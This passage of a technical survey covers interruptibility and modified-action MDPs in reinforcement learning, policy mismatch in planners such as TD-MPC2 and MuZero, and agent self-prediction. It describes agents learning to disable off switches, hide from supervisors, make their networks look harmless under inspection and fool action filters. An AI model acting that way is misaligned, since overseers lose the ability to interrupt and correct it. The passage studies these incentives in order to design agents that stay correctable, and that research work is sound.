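Q-learning has this property because its update uses the best next action, whatever action an operator imposes. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't have it. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example in which one course of action is worth 2 without interruptions and another is worth 1.8. If an operator interrupts the first at least half the time, its value falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to choose the second. They fix this with a variant called Safe Sarsa, which updates its estimates using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

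These proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. An operator who always interrupts at the same spot could prevent that, so Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of an interruption start below 1 and rise toward it. They also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown.

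### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis from interruptions to any interference with an agent's actions. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. The model assumes that the action the agent chooses is the one carried out.

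Their modified-action Markov decision process drops this assumption by adding one more part:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π.

The virtual policy is π, and the empirical policy is the resulting behavior. The two are the same if nothing interferes. For a drunk agent heading for the gold in the original whisky game, the virtual policy moves right 100 percent of the time, while the empirical policy moves right 32.5 percent.

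P_A can also represent a worn motor, a rule that forbids certain actions, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit on cheaper hardware. It may depend on the whole policy, not just on what the policy does in the current state. The model therefore covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity and lets the agent proceed only if that activity looks acceptable.

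### What each objective counts

A learning algorithm aims for a policy that meets some mathematical objective. Langlois and Everitt study four such objectives. All four lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but they can lead to different policies when something alters the agent's actions.

Reward maximization: choose the π with the highest average of r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

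Bellman optimality: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Virtual policy value: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π

Empirical policy value: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from P_A

Under the last three, the agent then takes the action with the highest Q.

**Reward maximization** takes every alteration into account. Evolution strategies do this by trying out many policies, adding up the reward each one actually earns, and moving toward the better ones. By Proposition 1, the resulting policy is optimal in the altered process, which is true by definition because "optimal" means earning the most reward there.

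Q-learning aims for Bellman optimality, which ignores alterations to the agent's actions. Proposition 2 holds because P_A doesn't appear in the Bellman equation. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world in which the agent's choices always take effect, even if the agent has never experienced such a world.

**Virtual policy value**, the objective of virtual Sarsa, also ignores alterations. Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Safe Sarsa. P_A is again missing from the equation, so the estimates are those of an ordinary process. Proposition 3 follows directly from the standard theorem that a policy is optimal in such a process if it always picks the best action according to its own values.

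**Empirical policy value** accounts for alterations to later actions but not to the present one. It is the objective of empirical Sarsa, the version that learned to avoid the whisky. By Proposition 4, empirical Sarsa's estimates for any fixed policy are correct, because drawing a′ from P_A is equivalent to following the empirical policy in an ordinary process. But Q(s, a) is the value of action a if the agent actually takes it, so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q ignores the possibility that something will replace that action.

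Langlois and Everitt demonstrate this gap with a one-step game of three levers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The lever that gets pulled tends to be one the policy is least likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the best lever every time and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to put most of the probability on the worst lever and averaged 0.55.

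Empirical policy value may also have no solution. Suppose action 1 earns 2 and ends the game, action 2 loses 2 and ends the game, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. Action 2 is always worth less than action 1, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action never chooses action 2. With γ = 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9·2 = 2.8 under any policy that sometimes chooses action 1 and otherwise chooses action 3, so the agent should always choose action 3. But if it always does, the supervisor replaces its next choice with action 2, which makes action 3 worth 1 − 0.9·2 = −0.8, so the agent should choose action 1 instead. No policy is best by its own estimates, so empirical Sarsa has no policy to converge to.

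The objectives also differ in whether and how they encourage an agent to get around alterations. An agent can steer toward situations with less interference, such as by disabling a switch or hiding from a supervisor. It can also adapt its own policy, for instance by making its network look harmless when inspected. According to Langlois and Everitt, reward maximization encourages both, empirical policy value encourages only the first, and the other two objectives encourage neither.

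Langlois and Everitt derive these incentives from causal diagrams, a method that *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions. In one of its examples, a diagram of a recommender system supports opposite conclusions depending on how the system's designers obtained their model of the user. It lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this problem puts in doubt. It also redraws their diagram, because the original could suggest that the agent sees an alteration before it chooses. The criticism doesn't affect the four propositions, which follow from the equations alone.

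### Why the on-policy label doesn't predict behavior

Leike and colleagues explained the whisky result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It is on-policy, because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy instead of taking a maximum over actions, but it converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores alterations just as completely. The distinction also doesn't explain why empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are both on-policy, behaved differently in the lever game.

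The behavior depends on which next action enters the estimate. The two versions of Sarsa are the same algorithm in an ordinary process, so a programmer could write either one without noticing the choice. They differ only when something alters the agent's actions. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), describes the same division in causal terms: each algorithm accounts for some effects of an alteration and leaves out others.

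The length of the planning horizon doesn't explain the difference either, because none of the four objectives has a cutoff and all of them can use the same discount factor. Virtual Sarsa has the same policy mismatch as Q-learning.

### The experiment on two grids

Langlois and Everitt tested all four methods on versions of the off-switch and whisky games. Their agents kept a separate table entry for each action in each situation instead of using neural networks. The discount factor was 0.99, and episodes lasted at most 100 moves.

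They shrank the whisky room to four squares by two to make learning easier. They also biased the drunk agent's random moves away from the gold, because random moves hinder an agent less in a small room. Ninety percent of its moves were still random, but 40 percent of those went left, 40 percent down, 10 percent up and 10 percent right. A drunk agent that tried to go right did so only 19 percent of the time and went left 36 percent of the time.

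After training, they checked which way each policy was most likely to go where the routes first divide.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method did what the designers wanted in both games. The main text gives 15 runs per method and 100 million training steps, but an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps and reports that all 10 agreed.

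Virtual Sarsa's results on the off-switch grid were less consistent than the table suggests. Individual runs switched back and forth between strategies, and the average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate they used on that grid is probably the cause. They used it because learning was extremely slow with the shrinking rate that their convergence theorems require. The theorems also require the agent to try every action in every state, which is impossible in a square where the supervisor always overrides it. The theorems therefore don't strictly cover the off-switch runs, even though the final behavior matches their predictions.

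The experiment confirms the equations in two very small worlds, but it doesn't account for policy-gradient methods, an important family that adjusts a policy directly, making actions that led to high reward more likely. One of them, REINFORCE, earned −0.54 in the lever game, less than any of the other four methods, and Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to later work. The agent that pressed the button in 2017 was trained with A2C, which belongs to the same family.

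### Why the same omission helps in one game and hurts in the other

The supervisor's interruption and the whisky both replace the agent's chosen moves with other moves and lower its score, so nothing in the reward distinguishes them. But the designers want the robot to choose as if interruptions didn't happen, because they interrupt it for reasons that its reward leaves out, such as the safety of the workers. They have no such reason to want a drunk robot, so they want it to take the whisky's effect into account when it chooses.

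Q-learning overrates the short route in both games, measured by the agent's own reward. This makes the whisky look safer than it is, and leaving the switch alone look more rewarding than it is. The second error benefits the supervisor. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent was likewise easier both to correct and to damage.

Ignoring alterations is also useful when the supervisor will be present only during training. Suppose a safety driver steers a learning car back whenever it is about to leave the road. The car may come to rely on these rescues if its learning rule counts them, whereas a rule that ignores them trains the car to evaluate each maneuver as if nobody would step in. Counting alterations can also teach an agent to defeat a safeguard. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block some of its actions.

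The Alignment Forum summary of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* describes agents that ignore alterations as corrigible, which is true only in a limited sense. The Q-learning robot leaves the button alone because pressing it would take extra moves. If the button were on the direct route, or came with a bonus that outweighed the detour, the robot would press it and disable its off switch without aiming to escape control.

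### Choosing what counts as the environment

Langlois and Everitt suggest that one algorithm could behave well in both games if its designers treat the two kinds of interference differently. When the supervisor interrupts, the agent should record the action that really happened, so that Q-learning ignores the interruption. After the whisky, it should record the action it chose, so that Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and the agent avoids the flask. They base this suggestion on their propositions and don't test it.

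In 2017, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that, during an interruption, the agent learned from the move that happened (up) rather than the one it had proposed (left). Without the change, it would have recorded that moving left in the corridor often fails, which would have given it a reason to press the button.

The remedy works only if the alteration depends on what the policy does in the current state. A supervisor might instead stop a robot in the loading bay because its program would drive too fast in the corridor. The robot's state and action in the loading bay may be ordinary, so no rule that predicts what happens next from them alone can represent the supervisor's decision.

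Designers also have to decide in advance which changes are corrections and which are damage, because the learning rule can't distinguish them. If the agent records executed actions by default, it will ignore any kind of damage that nobody anticipated, and a robot could break as a result. Recording chosen actions by default would instead teach it to avoid any new kind of interruption, so a robot might resist its supervisors.

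Even with an off switch, people don't always want the agent to be completely ignorant of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that its operators shut down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. It shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, for example by not starting a delicate job at 1:55. It therefore has to predict the interruption without trying to prevent it, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest this may require a completely different solution.

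## Controllers and game players that plan with learned models

Langlois and Everitt's two versions of Sarsa differed only in whose next action they used to estimate value. The same choice arises in designing some of the most capable robot controllers. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses a terminal value to estimate the rewards after that. This value is calculated as if a separate policy will take over after the third step, although the planner will still be in control.

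### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

At each decision, TD-MPC2 scores its candidate plans in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the latest observation, such as joint angles or a camera image, into a list of 512 numbers called the latent state.
2. The planner draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions. A policy network, which maps a latent state directly to an action, proposes 24 of them. The others are random variations on the plan from the previous decision.
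3. The world model predicts the reward and the next latent state for every action in every sequence.
4. A value network adds a terminal value for the latent state in which each sequence ends.
The planner repeats the scoring around the 64 best sequences, then carries out one action and replans. The world model never reconstructs the camera image. Hansen and colleagues train it to predict only what the planner needs, namely latent states, rewards and values. Even so, the search is expensive. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, count 9,216 calls to the world model for a single decision, which is 512 candidates times 3 steps times 6 rounds.

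### A value estimate for a policy that doesn't act

The value network learns by bootstrapping. Suppose the robot took action a in latent state z, received reward r and reached z′. The network then shifts its estimate toward

r + γ·Q(z′, p(z′))

where p(z′) is the action the policy network would choose in z′. In reality the planner chooses the next action, and it may choose differently. The network therefore learns what the robot would earn if it took action a and then let the policy network act from then on. The terminal value uses the same assumption. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) gives it as the value of the plan's last latent state combined with the policy network's action there.

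In Langlois and Everitt's terms, TD-MPC2 learns a virtual policy value, and the planner alters the policy network's actions. TD-MPC2 usually assumes its later behavior will be worse than it turns out to be, whereas the Q-learning agent that drank the whisky wrongly assumed its later behavior would be ideal.

One reason for the design is that it saves computation. Each training update uses 256 short stretches of experience. Running the full search for three steps of each would take about 7 million calls to the world model, while running the policy network takes almost no computation.

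The two policies can be very different. Spieler and Behnke tested trained TD-MPC2 agents with the planner and then with the policy network alone:

| Task | Score with the planner | Score of the policy network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 595 | 551 |
| Walking, dog-shaped robot | 933 | 298 |
| Walking, simple humanoid | 899 | 142 |
| Running, humanoid with hands | 136 | 8 |

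On the pendulum, the terminal value corresponds roughly to the behavior that will follow, but on the running task it corresponds to the behavior of a robot that can barely move forward.

### Large errors on complex robots

A value network's estimates can also be wrong for the policy it is supposed to evaluate. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) let TD-MPC2's policy network act alone for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted reward with the value network's estimate at the start. They averaged the results over three training runs.

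| Task | Error | Estimate as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 15% | 1.15 |
| Dog-Trot | 231% | 3.3 |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 746% | 8.5 |
| Humanoid with hands, run | 2,159% | 22.6 |

All four errors are overestimates. The hopper is a one-legged robot with 4 numbers to set in each action, while the humanoid has 61.

Lin and colleagues trace the errors to the data. The robot's recorded experience consists entirely of actions the planner took, but the learning target uses the value of the policy network's action. If the record contains few actions like it, the value network's estimate is unreliable. The policy network is also trained to pick whichever action has the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated estimates back to earlier situations. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning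 to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that the poor estimates in turn make the planner worse.

An ordinary learning agent would discover such mistakes by acting on them. If it overrates a move, it makes the move and gets a worse result than it predicted. A planner may never make the move, because its three-step search finds something better.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a world of six states, two of which end the episode. The planner knows the reward in every state and looks one step ahead, but one of its terminal values is too high. In the simplified version below, all the numbers except the reward of 10 are invented. The agent starts on the left or the right and finishes at A or B. Neither finish is worth anything beyond the reward for the trip, but the agent believes B is worth an extra 5.

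| Start | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 | A | 10 |
| Right | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | B | 0 |

As long as every episode starts on the left, the agent behaves perfectly and learns nothing about B. The first time it starts on the right, it loses 2 points because of the old error. An agent that went to whichever finish had the higher estimate would have gone to B at once, received nothing and corrected the estimate.

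In this small world, one visit to B repairs the damage, so the example shows a delay in learning rather than a permanent fault. Lin and colleagues argue that the delay becomes serious on complex robots because new errors build on old ones faster than experience removes them.

### How much the errors can cost

Their Theorem 3.1, adapted from earlier work by Sikchi, Zhou and Held, limits how far the planner's performance can stay below the best possible as training continues:

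shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) · [ C + ε_p/2 + ε_v·γᴴ·(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² ]

C = ε_m·R·(γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)·γᴴ⁻¹) + ε_m·H·γᴴ·V_max

The three errors come from different parts of the controller:

- ε_m is the world model's largest error in predicting the next situation.
- ε_p is the amount the search loses by missing the best plan.
- ε_v is the value network's largest error about the policy network's true value.

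R is the largest possible reward per step and V_max the largest possible value estimate. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and V_max = 100, the formula multiplies each error by these amounts:

| Horizon | World-model error | Search error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 19,800 | 100 | 3.9 million |
| 3 steps | 19,800 | 34 | 1.3 million |
| 50 steps | 19,800 | 2.5 | 61,000 |

Looking three steps ahead instead of one cuts the influence of the value error to a third, which fits Lin and colleagues' explanation of why TD-MPC2 often works well despite bad value estimates. The multiplier for the world model doesn't change when V_max takes its largest possible value, because the parts that depend on H cancel and leave 2γ/(1 − γ)².

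The search error usually grows with the horizon, because there are many more plans to search, so a very long horizon is not necessarily best. The bound is also too loose to guide a design. With a three-step horizon, a value error of just one ten-thousandth of a point allows a shortfall of 129 points, although the robot can earn at most 100 in total. In tests of trained agents, Spieler and Behnke found that a longer horizon sometimes lowered the score. They think this may be because the model is inaccurate beyond the horizon used in training.

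The formula has no separate term for policy mismatch, so mismatch matters here only if it makes ε_v large. ε_v compares the value network with the policy network, and the theorem assumes that the policy network itself improves through training.

A second theorem, meant to show that this happens, puts an upper limit on the performance gap between planner and policy network after each round of training. At three steps and γ = 0.99, the limit is more than 66 times the previous round's gap. Lin and colleagues conclude that we should always expect a large gap, but a growing upper limit doesn't show that the gap itself grows, so the measured scores are better evidence.

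They also compared horizons of one and three steps on the humanoid running task. With a one-step horizon, the value error grew almost steadily over 2 million training steps. With a three-step horizon, the error grew faster at first and then more slowly, but it never disappeared. The robot still ended up performing better with the longer horizon.

### Training the policy network to resemble the planner

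If the planner and the policy network behaved alike, the value estimate would describe the right policy and the robot's experience would contain the right actions. Lin and colleagues move the policy network toward the planner by adding one term to its training objective:

Q(s, a) − α·log p(a | s) + β·log μ(a | s)

The first term favors actions with high estimated value, and the second keeps some randomness in the policy. The new third term favors actions that the planner was likely to take in situation s, according to a record saved at the time. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. On hard tasks, the term is switched on only after the robot has begun to earn reward, because copying a planner that hasn't yet found anything useful can hinder learning.

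The value errors fell sharply on all four tasks. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for the humanoid with hands, average performance by the end of training was more than double TD-MPC2's. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has simpler robots, the average gain was slight. Three dog tasks improved clearly, but the humanoid tasks stayed about the same.

In two tasks, a policy network trained only to copy the planner, not to maximize value, did nearly as well. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the policy network close to actions the robot has tried.

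The saved record describes older and weaker versions of the planner, and *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) predicts that this will slow learning later in training. BMPC, a 2025 controller by Wang and colleagues, refreshes the record by running the current planner on remembered situations. But the fresh plans may contain actions the robot has never carried out, so the value and world models may be unreliable for them. *EfficientTDMPC* penalizes uncertain plans during the refresh, aiming to keep the record both current and reliable.

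On the simpler robots, BMPC's policy network learned to copy the planner well enough to perform almost as well without it. In Spieler and Behnke's tests on the Control Suite tasks, the network averaged 706 alone and 711 with the planner, while TD-MPC2 scored 367 without its planner and 657 with it. On HumanoidBench, BMPC still had a large gap, scoring 428 with the policy network alone and 769 with the planner.

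Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, offer one explanation for the remaining gap. The search is partly random, so from the same position it may find two different good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The usual policy network describes its actions with a bell curve, which has only one peak, so it can't represent both plans and may put the peak between them, where the obstacle is. Their controller instead uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can represent several peaks.

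They measured value errors against the planner's return, which is the relevant comparison for a terminal value. On the humanoid running task, the average error after 2 million steps was 76 percent for BMPC, 29 percent for BOOM (another recent controller), and about 7 percent for their own controller. Across the humanoid tasks, their controller scored 12 percent higher than BOOM and 57 percent higher than BMPC.

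The ability to represent several plans may be necessary, but it evidently isn't enough. When they replaced the diffusion model with a different kind of network that can also represent several peaks, the replacement did no better than the bell curve on a dog-running task.

### Errors in both directions

Ye and Elsheikh divide the error of a terminal value into two parts:

estimate − planner's value = (estimate − network's value) + (network's value − planner's value)

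"Network" here means the policy network. The first part is a learning error, which is the part Lin and colleagues measured. The second is the policy mismatch itself, which is negative whenever the planner does better than the policy network.

For example, suppose the policy network would earn 10 points from some position, the planner would earn 60, and the estimate is 40. The estimate is 300 percent too high by Lin and colleagues' measure, which compares it with the policy network's 10 points, but a third too low as a forecast of the 60 points the robot will earn by using the planner.

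The published figures are consistent with this reversal. On the slide task, TD-MPC2's estimate was 8.5 times the policy network's return, but in Spieler and Behnke's tests the planner's return was about 17 times the network's. Together, these ratios would put the estimate at about half of the planner's return. The same calculation for the running task would put the estimate about a third above the planner's return. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different training runs, and one set is discounted while the other covers whole episodes.

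Spieler and Behnke found more direct evidence on a dog-running task. Using Lin and colleagues' procedure, they found that TD-MPC2 first overestimated values during training and later underestimated them. They then ran the dog with BMPC's much stronger policy and used other value networks to score the resulting behavior.

A value network trained without planning greatly underestimated the strong policy. It gave nearly the same value to every episode, good or bad, although its errors had been small for its own weaker policy. Spieler and Behnke infer that it had never encountered the actions that lead to high reward. A value network trained with TD-MPC2's planner also underestimated the strong policy, but by much less, and it was quite accurate for the poorer episodes.

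These findings come from three training runs on one task, so they don't show which direction is more common. They are a counterexample to the claim that short-horizon planners with learned terminal values are always overoptimistic.

### When a wrong value changes the choice

A planner compares plans, so an error that lowers every plan's score equally does no harm. Suppose a robot's three-step plan can end on an open floor or at the start of a narrow beam, with these invented rewards afterward:

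| End of the plan | Policy network in control | Planner in control |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 50 | 60 |
| Narrow beam | 5 | 70 |

If the terminal value is estimated for the policy network, the robot chooses the open floor, even though the planner would have crossed the beam safely and earned 10 points more. The beam looks riskier than it is because the estimate is based on the network, which is clumsier than the planner. If the planner were 10 points better than the network on both the beam and the floor, the estimate would still be based on the wrong controller, but the robot would choose correctly.

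The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot's battery patch. A terminal value for the policy network might underrate the unaltered robot by 20 points, but it would rate the patched robot just as low, because that robot still looks normal after three steps. The 20-point error cancels in the comparison, so the patch still looks 5 points better. Underestimating how well the planner will perform therefore doesn't protect against actions that damage it.

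None of these experiments tested a self-corrupting action, so applying their results to such actions is an inference. The planner and the policy network maximize the same reward, and none of the simulated robots' actions can change that objective. Training does change the robots' policies, but the learning updates happen whichever action a robot takes. The experiments do show that working controllers rely on a false assumption about what will choose future actions.

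A controller might at least notice when its value estimate is unreliable. TD-MPC2 has five value networks, and Spieler and Behnke found that episodes in which such networks disagreed more tended to have larger value errors and much lower scores. But penalizing disagreement requires care. When they added a penalty to trained TD-MPC2 agents, the average HumanoidBench score fell from 761 to 166, mostly because of one reaching task. The controller also couldn't use disagreement to detect the patch, because all five networks would have learned from the unaltered robot and could all produce the same wrong value.

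### World models and unfamiliar behavior

A planner that replaced the terminal value with a longer simulation would rely on the world model to predict later outcomes, and that model is also trained on the behavior of a particular policy.

MuZero, a well-studied program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, chooses moves by tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Unlike TD-MPC2, it trains its value network on the rewards it actually received while using search, plus the search's value estimate for what comes after. It also trains its policy network to copy the search. This largely avoids TD-MPC2's form of policy mismatch.

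Its world model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves, not the next image of the game. Ideally, such a model would give the right total reward for any policy, even if its internal states looked nothing like the game's real ones.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards MuZero's learned model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the real game gave. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

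For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead and became steadily worse over the 5 or 10 steps for which the agents had trained. He and colleagues then tried every possible series of 4 or 8 actions from sampled positions and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely series in all three games and at every stage of training they examined.

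Many of those unlikely series were poor choices, so the researchers also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, these early models made large errors. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

To find out how much this harms planning, He and colleagues removed the value network, so that the search depended only on the world model. In some tests they also removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search could explore any move. This unguided search worked well when it used the real game rules. With the learned model, it did much worse at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two games. Guidance from the policy network restored much of the performance, partly because it kept the search near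 familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

He and colleagues caution that these results apply to MuZero and may not hold for models trained in other ways. The environments were also small and had no randomness. But the problem they found is relevant to any agent that tries to predict what will happen after it is changed. The warehouse robot might know exactly how it would behave after the patch, including every trip to the charger. But if it had never worked a shift that way, its world model might still mispredict how many parcels would pile up. He and colleagues reported only the size of the errors, so their results don't show whether the altered future would look too good or too bad.

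### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Search can favor overestimates even when a world model's errors are unbiased on average. If the model overrates some plans and underrates others, a planner that looks for the highest score will tend to pick one that the model overrates.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They trained world models on recordings of expert behavior to predict one step at a time, but at test time a planner used the models to find a whole series of actions that would end near a goal. The researchers calculated how far from the goal the robot would actually have ended up, then subtracted the distance the model predicted. A positive difference means the plan is worse than the model predicted.

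They compared two ways of searching on 50 new routes through a simulated maze. One draws random plans and keeps the best, as TD-MPC2 does. The other, gradient-based planning, repeatedly calculates and makes the small change to the actions that would most improve the predicted result. It needs far fewer simulations, but as its predicted results improved, the real results did not, and the gap between them kept growing. Random search showed practically no gap.

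The same world model can be adequate for one planner and misleading for another. The gradient-based planner moves step by step into situations that the expert recordings never covered, where the model's errors are largest.

Agrawal and colleagues improved gradient-based planning by training the model on small disturbances chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. With that training, gradient-based planning matched or beat random search on six simulated tasks and a data set of real human movement, in a tenth of the time. They also tried running the planner's own plans in a simulator and training the model on what happened, but this didn't improve gradient-based planning.

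### Imagining ahead without planning at each step

During training, the original Dreamer agent uses its world model to imagine 15 steps into the future, adds value estimates, and improves its policy network using the result. When it acts, the policy network chooses each action directly, without search. Later versions, including DreamerV3, also act this way.

Dreamer's fifteen-step horizon is five times as long as TD-MPC2's but still covers only a small part of the future. If every step brings the same reward and γ = 0.99, those steps supply at most 14 percent of the total, and the rest must come from the value estimate. Dreamer's value network has the advantage of learning about the same policy that will act, so there is no built-in mismatch between the two as long as the policy stays as it was in training.

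Giving up search at decision time can also lower scores. When Spieler and Behnke added a planner to the original Dreamer, its average score rose from 751 to 836 on a running task and from 182 to 298 on a hopping task. Their planner starts from five action sequences proposed by the policy network and adjusts each one slightly, so it stays close to the policy that the value network describes. Staying close to the policy limited the planner when the policy network was poor. With TD-MPC2's trained networks, it averaged 433 on the Control Suite tasks, compared with 367 for the policy network alone and 657 for TD-MPC2's own search, which can move further from the policy.

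## Agents that predict their own future actions

An agent could avoid TD-MPC2's policy mismatch by learning to predict its own actions and estimating future value on the assumption that it will take them. It would then have a self-model, which the planners that accepted the warehouse patch lacked. But no agent can model itself completely, and a self-model learned from past behavior may be inaccurate if the agent has just changed.

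### Why an agent can't model itself completely

A complete model of an embedded agent's world has to include the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, so an embedded agent has to use a simplified model of itself.

A prediction can also change what it predicts. *Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping an unfinished road when the construction crew can see the map and builds the road to prove it wrong, so any map will be false.

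Complete certainty about one's own choice causes trouble too. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and is certain that it will take the ten. To evaluate the five, it calculates

P(outcome | takes five) = P(outcome and takes five) / P(takes five)

The numerator and denominator are both zero, so the result is undefined. For the same reason, an agent that was certain to refuse a patch couldn't work out what the patch would do.

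### Trusting a later self without simulating it

A later self that reasons better is especially hard to predict. If an agent could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be just as smart. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle.

Vingean reflection means trusting a successor on general grounds, without being able to predict its specific actions. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they could infer from how it searched for them that it would try to win. Similarly, a chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what the extra thoughts will be, but expects them to be about how to win.

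Standard decision theory has no good way to describe an agent that trusts its later self to choose well without knowing what it will choose. The theory assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so an agent that knows its later self will choose well also knows what that self will choose.

Under Vingean reflection, the warehouse robot only has to judge whether it would still be trying to sort parcels after the patch, not foresee each trip to the charger. It might be right to trust a patch that makes it a better sorter even if it can't predict some of the moves that result.

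### The self-reference obstacle

Formal proof is an obvious way to justify trust. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent considers installing a successor that also acts only on proofs, it could approve the successor by showing that whatever the successor proves is true.

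If an agent and its successor use the same formal system, the agent can't prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove that all its own proofs are reliable. The agent therefore can't approve even an obviously safe successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Adding an axiom that says the system's own proofs are reliable makes the system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove that any action is good.

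Fallenstein and Soares show the danger of unjustified trust with an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or find a good argument that someone will press it later, so waiting seems fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The naive jar planner also postponed forever, but it did so because its planning window kept moving, whereas the button agent considers the whole future.

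One partial solution lets each agent approve only successors that use a slightly weaker formal system, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Another uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can prove that the next is reliable for certain kinds of claims, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems outside formal logic, because a system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same button paradox.

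### Self-AIXI

An agent can also predict its later actions from its past ones. AIXI, the idealized agent described earlier, searches through all possible futures and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, an agent introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt et al., 2023), replaces that search with predictions of its own actions.

Self-AIXI keeps a list of candidate environments, ν, and a list of candidate policies that it might itself be following, π. Each candidate has a weight, w(ν | h) or ω(π | h), which rises or falls according to how well the candidate has predicted the history h. The value of an action a is

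Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(h, a; π, ν)

The sum covers every pair of a policy and an environment. Q(h, a; π, ν) is the discounted reward from taking action a in environment ν and following policy π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. It chooses only its present action and predicts everything after that. This is close to the realistic value function, except that the agent has to learn its later policy.

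For example, suppose the agent earns 10 points for pressing a switch twice in a row, and its self-model gives a 50 percent chance that it will press at any step. The first press is worth 5 points, so the agent presses, then presses again to collect the 10. Both presses enter its history, and once the self-model predicts a second press with 90 percent probability, the first press is worth 9 points.

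The agent improves by only one action at a time, but its predictions come to include the earlier improvements. If the list of policies is broad enough, the self-model can also learn that the agent keeps improving. In experiments, a simplified self-predicting agent did better than a simplified AIXI-style planner in three environments and equally well in two.

### What the convergence proof assumes

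Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches the best possible, judged by its own beliefs about the environment. The proof requires the true environment to be among those Self-AIXI considers, and Self-AIXI's own policy to be among its candidate policies. The second condition is harder to meet because the agent's policy depends on the whole list of candidates, so adding the policy to the list can change the policy.

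Catt and colleagues left this problem to later work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Agents that use this oracle still need unlimited computing power.

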